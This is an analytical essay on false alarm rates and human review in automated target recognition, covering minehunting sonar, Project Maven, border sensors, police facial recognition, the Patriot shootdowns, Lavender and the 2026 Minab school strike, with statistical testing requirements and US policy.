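The Navy had a similar problem with a helicopter-mounted laser system that searches for mines near the surface. After a test in fiscal 2012, DOT&E found that the system produced many false contacts, which would lengthen mine clearance. By 2015, repeated passes had reduced false contacts to the acceptable level in favourable conditions. DOT&E warned that crews might have to wait for less favourable conditions to improve.

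### Minehunting results that don't transfer

The number of objects that look like mines varies with the seabed, even from one bay to the next. DOT&E's *Surface Mine Countermeasures (SMCM) Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (UUV)* (fiscal 2019) reports that the Navy tested Knifefish, an underwater drone, in areas similar to those where the developers had trained and tuned the software that classifies its contacts, so DOT&E could not tell how well Knifefish would perform elsewhere. A false alarm density measured on a familiar seabed could be many times too low for an unfamiliar one, even with the same software and threshold.

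The recent evidence is thinner than the older evidence. The Navy now uses an uncrewed boat to tow a newer version of the sonar, the AN/AQS-20C. In June 2025, the Secretary of the Navy certified that Littoral Combat Ships with this equipment, together with other mine-clearance units, could replace the older Avenger-class minehunters in the Middle East. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, from its fiscal 2025 report, states that the Navy ran no operational tests of the package that year. The Navy put the laser detector and the neutraliser into service in 2016 without a full operational test, and has since supplied too little data from their use to show whether the package is effective. Its programme office doesn't intend to carry out the missing evaluation.

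Retired captains who had served on minesweepers told Military Times that the new ships were less effective than the ones they replaced, which they blamed on technical limits and malfunctions (*The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East*, 2026). Their criticism is informed opinion, and DOT&E found that the data are insufficient to confirm or refute it.

### Sonar operators and software compared

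*A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects* (Barngrover and colleagues, 2013) tested people and software on the same sonar images and compared several ways of combining the two. Viewers used the same kind of rapid display and brain-signal cap as in CT2WS. The 450 images contained 150 inert mines that researchers had placed in San Diego Bay, according to UC San Diego's *Computer scientists combine computer vision and brain computer interface*.

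The researchers first showed viewers the whole of each image, cut into 16 pieces and flashed up in quick succession. Viewers did poorly because a mine filled only a small part of each piece and they had no time to search the rest. The software then screened the images, and viewers saw only small pictures centred on what it had flagged. Every viewer did better with screening than without it, but only some improved on the software's own results, and others made them worse.

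So whether human review helped depended on the reviewer. Barngrover and colleagues attributed the differences between reviewers to how well each person recognised mine-like objects and coped with the rapid display. A navy that measured only the average might conclude that human review added little, when it could have gained a lot by choosing the right people.

Raising the software's threshold removed many false cues but few correct cues to mines. The software had trouble telling the remaining false cues from mines, but people would not necessarily have the same trouble. In the face recognition study in the previous section, the errors left by a stricter threshold were harder for people too. The sonar software looked for simple patterns of light and dark, which may be less like human vision than a modern face recognition network is, and that would make its errors less like a person's.

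The researchers also kept the prevalence of mines at 4% of the images viewers saw, so each image of a mine needed 24 without one. The software had screened out most of the background, leaving too few empty images, so they added known empty ones, the reverse of seeding a queue with test targets. On a real mission, nobody would know how many to add. Barngrover and colleagues suggest starting from an estimate based on past missions, then running the images again with more empty ones if too many produce a strong response.

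The best results came from training a second program on 34 measurements of each picture and the strength of each viewer's brain response, instead of letting the viewer overrule the software. This program outperformed both the software alone and the software with its best single viewer. However, one version used responses from six people and the other from five, so the gain came partly from having more reviewers. The test set contained only about 75 mines, which makes small differences unreliable.

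People and software can also divide the images between them. Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014), in *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, proposed strategies for sharing sonar work and tried them with human operators on a real recognition task. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* (2019) describes a test with images from mine countermeasures exercises off the Belgian coast. The researchers first mapped how hard it was to recognise objects on each part of the seabed, then used the map to assign images to expert operators or software. This resembles the referral rule for radar operators in the section on review time, but it sorts images by location before anyone has looked for a target. A navy could therefore plan its operators' workload before deploying the sonar.

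### Recognition cues aboard JSTARS

Aircrew looking for missile launchers have less time than sonar analysts, because a launcher can drive away. In 1997, the US Air Force flew recognition software on JSTARS, a radar aircraft that watches vehicles on the ground. For *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration* (1998), Riegler, Stewart and colleagues collected the opinions of four operators and observed an 11-hour flight. The software drew boxes on radar images around possible mobile missile launchers and labelled each launcher by the state of its missile, such as "TEL UP" for a missile raised to fire. The operator checked the image and reported the launcher's position to a fighter by voice, so accepting a false cue could send the fighter to the wrong place.

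All four operators found the cue boxes useful, and none thought they cluttered the display. On a scale where 3 meant no effect and 5 a significant improvement, the operators rated the boxes' effect on their situational awareness at 4.75 on average. Three operators also rated the effect on workload, and their average of 3.7 indicated a slight reduction.

These are opinions. Riegler and colleagues did not measure the system's accuracy or report a false alarm rate, the number of launchers found or the time per check. Two of the four operators noted beside some answers that they had seen the system only in a laboratory demonstration. One wrote that the new display gave a "greater degree of confidence" in the identification. A year earlier, See and colleagues had found that cue boxes on radar images raised confidence without raising accuracy, so confidence is poor evidence that the cues worked.

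Three operators wanted the software's confidence shown beside each cue, and one suggested a simple figure such as 60%, 70% or 80%, which he thought operators would need for targeting decisions. The system already calculated a probability, but operators had to open a separate window to see it. That window got the worst workload score, 2.3, so they seem to have wanted the number without the extra steps.

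A confidence figure can also mislead, because the same software has much lower precision where targets are rare (see the section on false alarm counts). If the software gives an object an 80% chance of being a launcher, that figure might be right on a test range, where launchers are common, but far too high in a desert full of lorries. The display would have to adjust the figure for how common targets are in the area, or operators would need to know that it doesn't.

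The operators also wanted to be able to turn the cues off, and Riegler and colleagues recommended a simple on/off switch. The prototype already let operators hide symbols and choose a different colour for boxes from each of the software's three stages, from first detection to final identification. An operator who hid the early-stage boxes would see fewer false cues but miss more launchers, so each operator could in effect choose an operating point without changing the software's threshold.

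Operators wanted a switch partly because of how the display was designed. Opening the radar images hid the normal map of moving vehicles, and one operator complained of losing track of the wider situation. He wanted the cues on the normal display, because "otherwise, this becomes one person's only task". An operator with other duties can't spend a whole flight checking cues, even if the cues are good.

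### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to flag objects in drone video, which arrived faster than analysts could watch it. The software marks vehicles, buildings and other objects, and an analyst decides what they are.

Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported the best-known comparison with analysts, using figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. People in the corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. In snow, Maven's figure could fall to 30% or lower. These figures are now out of date, because vision models have improved greatly since then. They also don't include a false alarm rate, so readers can't tell whether Maven produced one false cue for each real one or a hundred.

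Even so, the percentages help show when a weak cueing system is worth using. Suppose they are the shares of tanks found, and an analyst looks only at what the software flags. If the analyst accepts 84% of real tanks, the two together find about 50%, compared with 84% for the analyst alone. In snow they would find 25%. An analyst with time to look at every image should therefore do so. But if analysts can examine only a tenth of the images without help, they will find about 8% of the tanks, and using the software would find about three times as many even in snow.

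Maven is now used for far more than drone video. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of the programme, reported in May 2025 that Maven had more than 20,000 active users. The number of users does not measure accuracy, and growth can make an old accuracy figure less useful because every new region, sensor and type of target changes the mix of objects that the software might mistake for a target. Commanders also use Maven to plan strikes, where a false cue that gets past the analyst has much worse consequences than lost time.

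### Border sensors and towers

Along the US border, the Border Patrol had buried thousands of sensors that reacted to vibration, metal or heat. They could detect that something had passed but couldn't identify it, so agents used to have to drive out to check an alert. In *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders*, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (2005) found that more than 90% of responses to sensor alerts were false alarms, with causes including local traffic, trains and animals.

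Only 2% of alerts on the southwest border led to an arrest, and fewer than 1% on the northern border. The 2% figure depends on the agents' response as well as the sensors' precision. Agents did not respond to every alert, and some alerts were probably caused by people who had left before an agent arrived.

The sensors might have been much more useful if they had been linked to the cameras that the Border Patrol already had on poles nearby. That was the original plan, but the cameras did not turn automatically towards a sensor that had gone off. If an agent could check an alarm through a camera in ten seconds instead of driving out and back for an hour, the formula for the review-time ceiling implies that the same agent could handle 360 times as many false alarms.

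Newer towers make that link automatically. When the tower's radar detects movement, a camera turns towards it, and software classifies the object as a person, vehicle or animal before alerting an agent. The budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025 provided about $6.2 billion for border technology. It barred spending that money on surveillance towers unless US Customs and Border Protection had tested and accepted them as having "autonomous" capabilities. The law defines these as using sensors and artificial intelligence to identify items of interest that staff would otherwise have to find themselves.

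An "autonomous" tower is a cueing system as long as an agent decides what to do about each alert. The law sets no maximum false alarm rate. A sensible limit would depend on whether agents can settle most alerts by looking at the picture. If they can, dozens of false alerts a day from cattle may be only a nuisance. But at night or at long range, the picture may show only a warm shape, and someone has to drive out to check it.

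A border agent who mistakes a person for a cow may leave someone in the desert without water, whereas a false alarm wastes a trip. The harm that can come from rejecting a true cue is another reason to set a low threshold and invest in a better picture for the agent.

### Live facial recognition by police

Police who use live facial recognition also have a person review every alert, but they need a very low false alarm rate. A camera scans the faces of passersby, and software compares each one with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When a match scores above the threshold, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

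In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in 203 deployments of facial recognition cameras, according to its annual report on the technology. The force made 962 arrests and counted ten false alerts, about one for every 300,000 faces.

Much higher rates would still sound low. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the software for the National Physical Laboratory. At one threshold, with 10,000 people on the watchlist, it recognised 89% of those on the list who walked past and gave a false alert for about one in 6,000 other people. The table applies that rate and a looser one to 3.1 million faces. It assumes one correct alert for each of the 962 arrests:

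| False alerts per face | False alerts in a year | Per deployment | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,100 | 15 | 24% |
| 1 in 6,000 | about 520 | 2.5 | 65% |
| 1 in 310,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 99% |

A looser threshold would also produce some extra correct alerts, which the table leaves out. Even so, at one false alert per 1,000 faces, about three in four alerts would be wrong because true matches are rare. The force made only about one arrest for every 3,200 faces scanned.

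The false alert rate also depends on the size of the watchlist, because the software compares each face with everyone on it. In Mansfield's test, cutting the list from 10,000 people to 1,000 lowered the rate from one in 6,000 to one in 60,000. A force that adds names to its watchlist therefore raises the false alert rate unless it also raises the threshold.

The acceptable rate is limited by the mistakes officers make in review, not by their time, since they could easily review 15 false alerts in a deployment lasting several hours. In the face recognition study in the previous section, volunteers accepted 21% of the most convincing wrong matches. If officers did the same, 520 false alerts a year would lead to about 110 mistaken stops, and ten would lead to about two. Officers may do better than the volunteers, but they have to decide in the street before the person walks away, and they know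 the system is nearly always right.

The BBC reported in 2024 that officers near London Bridge had stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a wrong match. They held him for about 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints, and let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport. False alerts can also affect some groups more than others. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's figures involved Black people, although ten cases are too few to measure the difference precisely.

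An analyst can zoom in on a doubtful box in a radar image without affecting the object in it, but an officer who is unsure about a face match may stop the person and ask for identification. The person stopped then bears part of the burden of review, r in the cueing rule, even if the officer reaches the right answer. Officers can reduce that burden by rejecting doubtful matches from the pictures alone, but they will then miss some wanted people.

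## When a cueing tool is used to decide attacks

A false alarm rate chosen for cueing is acceptable only while a reviewer rejects most of the false cues. If the reviewer goes from accepting 2% of false cues to accepting all of them, the same software at the same threshold causes 50 times as many wrong attacks.

### How the check weakens

Reviewers who are short of time may start approving some cues without looking at them. Suppose a reviewer properly checks a share c of the cues and approves the rest. Then

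effective f = c × f + (1 − c)

With f at 2% for the cues the reviewer does check, 1,000 false cues lead to:

| Share of cues checked | Effective f | False alarms after review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 20 |
| 99% | 3% | 30 |
| 90% | 12% | 118 |
| 50% | 51% | 510 |
| None | 100% | 1,000 |

A reviewer who checks nine out of ten cues lets through six times as many false alarms as one who checks them all. The share of true cues accepted, h, also rises, because unchecked cues are all accepted, including real targets the reviewer might have rejected by mistake. A commander who counted only the targets hit would think the system had improved.

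How the system handles unchecked cues matters as much as how many there are. Suppose 100 false cues arrive in an hour, and the reviewer has time to check 60 and wrongly approves about one of them. If the system drops the other 40, only that one gets through, but if it treats them as approved, about 41 get through.

Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who has only the evidence that caused the software's error. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, and the reviewer can check only that entry, f is 1 for that building whether the review takes ten seconds or an hour. With sensor images, the reviewer may have less information than the software. In an example from *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the software receives 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel, while the person watches 30 frames a second at 8 bits per pixel.

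As h and f approach 1 and the review takes almost no effort, the cueing rule approaches the rule for a machine acting alone, and the threshold should rise accordingly. In the ten-target test, at a threshold of 0.4, a good reviewer produces a gain of 7.5 V, but one who approves everything would produce a loss of 42 V.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can recommend targets to its crew or fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Official inquiries examined both shootdowns, so the evidence is firmer than for more recent cases.

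On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad because they had to cover the many such missiles in use worldwide. The Patriot also got no reply to the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

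The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They believed the missile was heading for them, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their training had focused on general threats, with little on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked a wider view of the airspace, which might have shown them that the computer was wrong. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

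Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so a missile launched from an Iraqi aircraft was very unlikely. A track that resembled one was therefore weak evidence of an attack, and the crew should have been more sceptical of it.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* that the crew was told to bring the launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were available. On that account, it fired while the crew was still preparing to decide whether to attack.

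The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. That is a low rate per sortie, but two of the Patriot's 11 targets were friendly, counting only the nine missiles and the two aircraft. The Board described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, and called for more human oversight and control.

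The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed either another source of information or permission to wait. A faster reviewer would not have been enough. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and that danger is the best argument for automatic defence when a missile is one minute away. The argument has little bearing on attacking a building, because the building will still be there the next day.

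### Lavender

Lavender is Israeli military software that, according to press reports, scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The main account is an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army allowed routine use of its lists after a check of several hundred names found that about 90% were correct. According to them, officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) repeats the 20-second figure and the 10% error rate.

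The Israeli army rejected this description in 2024, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It added that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Both sides agree that a tool exists, but its role, its error rate and the 20-second checks remain allegations. The army's reply does not rule out the officers' account, because officers may not have had time to carry out the independent examination that the rule requires.

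The reported 10% is the share of marks that were wrong, which means a precision of 90%. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, gives Lavender a false-positive rate of 10–20%, but in the strict sense that rate is the share of non-militants who were marked. In a population of about 2.3 million, even 10% would be more than 200,000 people, several times the number the software reportedly marked. If 10% of 37,000 marks were wrong, the software wrongly marked 3,700 people, or about one in 600 non-militants. That would be a low false alarm rate for a tool that selects people for further investigation.

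Checking whether a marked person is a man catches only the wrongly marked women. If 95% of the wrongly marked people were men, f for this check would be 95%, and about 3,500 of the 3,700 would get through. The 20 seconds officers spent matter less than what they checked. Soldiers can usefully judge a picture in less time than that, but nobody can tell from a person's sex whether they belong to an armed group.

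Under the cost rule, attacking someone who has a 90% chance of being a target is justified only if a wrong attack is less than nine times as bad as a right one is good. The limit is probably lower for people who scored just above the threshold, because 90% is an average and they were probably militants less often than people with the highest scores. One officer told +972 that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. The sample check would not apply on those days, because it measured precision at the earlier threshold.

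The 90% figure also leaves out bystanders. A strike on a correctly identified militant at home counts as a success even if it kills his family.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), though other counts are higher. By late October the Pentagon had not published its own investigation, so most of what is known about the decision to strike comes from unnamed officials.

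The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's satellite image analysis showing that a wall had separated the school from the compound since some time between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own entrances and a playground. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that US databases still listed the site as a Guard facility. At least some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, describes an analyst's note that was missed and computer systems that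 did not exchange information.

On these accounts, the cause was outdated data, not software mistaking a school for a missile launcher in an image. The building was where the database placed it, but its label was years old. A stricter detection threshold would not have removed it from the list, and a test that used the same database as its list of real targets would have scored the strike as correct.

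Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, gave Congress a different account in May, saying that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base" (Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, 2026). A base on the other side of the wall would explain why the area was of interest, but would not by itself make the school a lawful target.

#### What part AI played

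The military used the Maven Smart System, the cueing and planning software that grew out of Project Maven, to help choose targets in Iran. According to EconoTimes's summary, Bloomberg's sources said Maven's recommended targets on the first day included the school's site. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the strike.

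Reports differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used with Maven. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Neither report shows that Claude selected the school.

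Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who hold people responsible. That view and Bloomberg's account could both be true if people failed to update the record, Maven passed it on, and other people then approved the target. Lawfare argues that the presence of AI is not the real problem, and recalls a 2021 US strike in Afghanistan that killed ten misidentified civilians. But a tool that speeds up target selection can spread old mistakes faster. If 1% of the records behind a list are out of date, a list of 100 targets contains one wrong site on average and a list of 1,000 contains ten.

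#### What people checked

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Cooper as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision about the school, but this was his own assessment. Even if both are right, f could still have been close to 1, because a human decision reduces false alarms only if the person can find out that the target is wrong.

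Evidence that could have done so existed. Semafor reported that reviewers with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, but that comparing old and current satellite images would have revealed the new walls and entrance. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) notes that planners reportedly produced the coordinates from old intelligence without checking current imagery. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts.

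Senior commanders may have had a more direct warning. Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Nobody has published how many targets carried such an alert. If nearly all of them did, commanders may have learned to disregard it, as operators do with alarms that are usually false, but the intelligence would still have been out of date.

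*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. Just Security describes that total as ten times the number the military could process before Maven. If an analyst needed an hour to compare each site with recent images, checking 1,000 sites would take 125 eight-hour shifts.

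Although the strikes took place within a day, analysts could have verified fixed sites in the weeks before the war, and commanders could have postponed strikes on any that remained unchecked. The Patriot crew had to decide quickly because of what looked like an incoming missile. Nothing reported so far suggests that the site at Minab itself imposed a deadline.

#### The September hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty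 International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon. Their warning is consistent with the calculations for a weak human check, but it is expert opinion about a general danger, not evidence from anyone who reviewed the Minab target.

The military has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI helps if it compares each database entry with a recent satellite image, because that gives the reviewer new evidence. Software that only processes the same entry again would repeat the mistake.

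### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That wording was still current in June 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted it to Congress in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The group, which campaigns for tighter rules, complained that federal law did not clearly prevent AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control.

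The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find candidates, cue the operator and guide the weapon to the target. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, which is the Patriot's role.

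Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against opponents who try to defeat it, and test it again after software changes. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for instructions. Operators must be able to understand its controls and see its status.

The 2023 text sets no maximum false alarm rate, no confidence level for tests and no minimum time for review. These omissions are defensible, because one number could not suit both a missile defence battery and a weapon that hunts vehicles near a town. But they leave each programme to decide what "appropriate" means. A reviewer who approves every cue in two seconds has exercised some level of judgement, and the directive contains no figure that a tester could use to show it was too little.

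The directive's approval process also leaves out software that recommends targets but does not control a weapon, because the process is for weapon systems. A planning tool can therefore supply the targets for 1,000 strikes without the senior review that a single new autonomous munition would need.

Global Security Review defends the existing arrangements, arguing that analysts verify intelligence, lawyers review targets and commanders decide. The Army's targeting manual leaves final approval with the commander. This process establishes who is responsible for a strike, but not how many false cues it catches. The reports about Minab suggest that several of these checks can fail on the same record.

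### The legal duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

Völkerrechtsblog argues that when a military uses AI to help select targets, the duty to verify includes making sure the AI is accurate and reliable. On this view, a commander who doesn't know a tool's false alarm rate has not finished verifying. The usual reply is that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time and does not require them to guarantee that every tool works. Under either view, a warning on the screen would count as available information.

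What is feasible depends on time, and the number of targets a military chooses to attack in a day affects how long it can spend on each. Lawyers who favour a strict reading would say that a military cannot create a shortage of time and then use it as an excuse.

States also disagree about new rules. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and for limits on the rest. The United States and some other military powers have preferred to rely on existing law and national reviews. Neither approach includes an agreed error rate.

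### Proving a very low false alarm rate

Suppose a military wants to let a cueing tool attack on its own in wide-area search, and requires fewer than 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, about the rate a wide-area munition such as LOCAAS would have needed. Testers would then have to show that the tool meets this requirement.

At a rate α, the chance of seeing no false alarm in A square kilometres is again e^(−αA). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001, testers need an area large enough that a tool with that rate would have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect result:

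e^(−0.001 × A) ≤ 0.05, so A ≥ about 3,000 square kilometres

A single false alarm ruins this test, and testers would then need more ground:

| False alarms seen | Area needed to show a rate below 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 km² |
| 1 | 4,740 km² |
| 2 | 6,300 km² |
| 5 | 10,500 km² |

Testers must choose the area in advance. If they keep adding ground until the tool passes, a bad tool has several chances to pass by luck, and the confidence falls below 95%.

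Many good tools would also fail the smallest test. A tool with a true rate of 0.0005, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of covering 3,000 square kilometres without a false alarm. Schachter says that verifying a rate of 0.001 requires an area close to that of Connecticut, about 14,000 square kilometres. A test of that size can allow seven false alarms, and the same tool would pass it about 60% of the time.

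Collecting that much imagery is easy, since a sensor that covers 4,000 square kilometres an hour needs 45 minutes for the smallest test. Checking the result needn't take long either, because testers have to investigate only the places the tool reports, and a tool close to the requirement would report about three false ones. Finding enough different ground is harder, because flying over the same 100 square kilometres 30 times mostly tests the tool on the same rocks.

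#### Conditions that need their own tests

A test in one desert is weak evidence of how a tool will perform in a forest. *Definitions and Performance Measures* groups the conditions that affect performance into targets, sensor, environment, software settings and the interactions between them, such as a vehicle parked against a treeline. Testers sort images into bins by condition. If the requirement must hold separately in four kinds of terrain, by day and by night, there are eight bins, and the minimum test area grows from 3,000 square kilometres to 24,000. Pooling the bins requires less area but can hide poor performance in one of them. A tool with no false alarms in seven bins and a rate of 0.008 in the eighth would average 0.001.

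Unanticipated conditions are a further problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that no one can reliably predict how trained models will behave outside the conditions they were trained in. The report accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy, but objects to extending autonomous targeting from the limited setting of air defence to ground operations and cities without closer attention from policymakers.

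Testing over empty ground also doesn't show how the tool handles confusers, which are objects that resemble targets. To show with 95% confidence that it would attack fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles, testers need to run it on about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without an error. Photographing 30 trucks 100 times each would not be enough, because repeated images of the same truck are not independent tests, and neither are repeated flights over one patch of desert.

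#### Testing the person and the machine together

If a tool stays in a cueing role, a supervisor needs to test its reviewers. To show that f, the fraction of false cues they accept, is below 1%, the supervisor has to give them about 300 of the machine's own false cues, and they must accept none. At a minute per cue this takes five hours, which is much less work than a test over thousands of square kilometres. The result holds only for reviewers who work at that pace and with the same kind of evidence, so cutting the review to 20 seconds would require another test.

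Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current evaluations of AI reveal little about over-reliance or about how people use AI under time pressure and within a chain of command. A laboratory reviewer who is under no pressure can reject a doubtful target without displeasing a superior. A realistic test would include a superior, a deadline and hundreds of other targets waiting for review.

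In 2005, the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board recommended that an independent body certify recognition systems before the service bought them. Dougherty applied this recommendation to both "automated" and "assisted" systems. Independence matters because developers often control the conditions that make a test easy. For example, a company that built the sensor can collect far more data from it than its competitors can, and tune its software to that data.

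Militaries also need records of real use, because nobody can calculate f without knowing which targets the software proposed, which ones people rejected and what was actually there. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that when asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, the US government said it could not determine whether AI had been involved.

### What to measure again before a tool acts alone

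A good record as a cueing tool is not enough to justify removing the reviewer, because it describes the tool and the reviewer together. The tool's developers could run it at its proposed attack threshold while people continue to make every decision, and record what it would have attacked. Before anyone lets it attack, they would need to measure:

- The false alarm rate at the new threshold, in each kind of terrain where the tool will operate. The rate at the cueing threshold cannot be scaled down to predict it.
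- The share of civilian vehicles, buildings and people that the tool would attack, from tests on many different examples.
- The probability of detection at the new threshold, which will be lower.
- How common real targets are in the area, because precision depends on it.
- How many of the tool's cues reviewers have been rejecting, and what evidence they used. If they relied on a second camera or a recent satellite image, the tool will need that evidence too.
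- How old the tool's maps and target records are, and how often a fresh check contradicts them.
- What reviewers did that was not part of recognising the target, such as noticing children nearby or cancelling an attack after the situation changed.
- How the tool responds to decoys, jamming and damaged sensors, and whether it stops when it should.

The developers also have to decide again how bad a false alarm is, because each one will now be an attack.

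These measurements apply only to the version of the software that was tested. If the developers retrain the model every month, a test with no false alarms over 3,000 square kilometres in January does not show that February's version meets the requirement.
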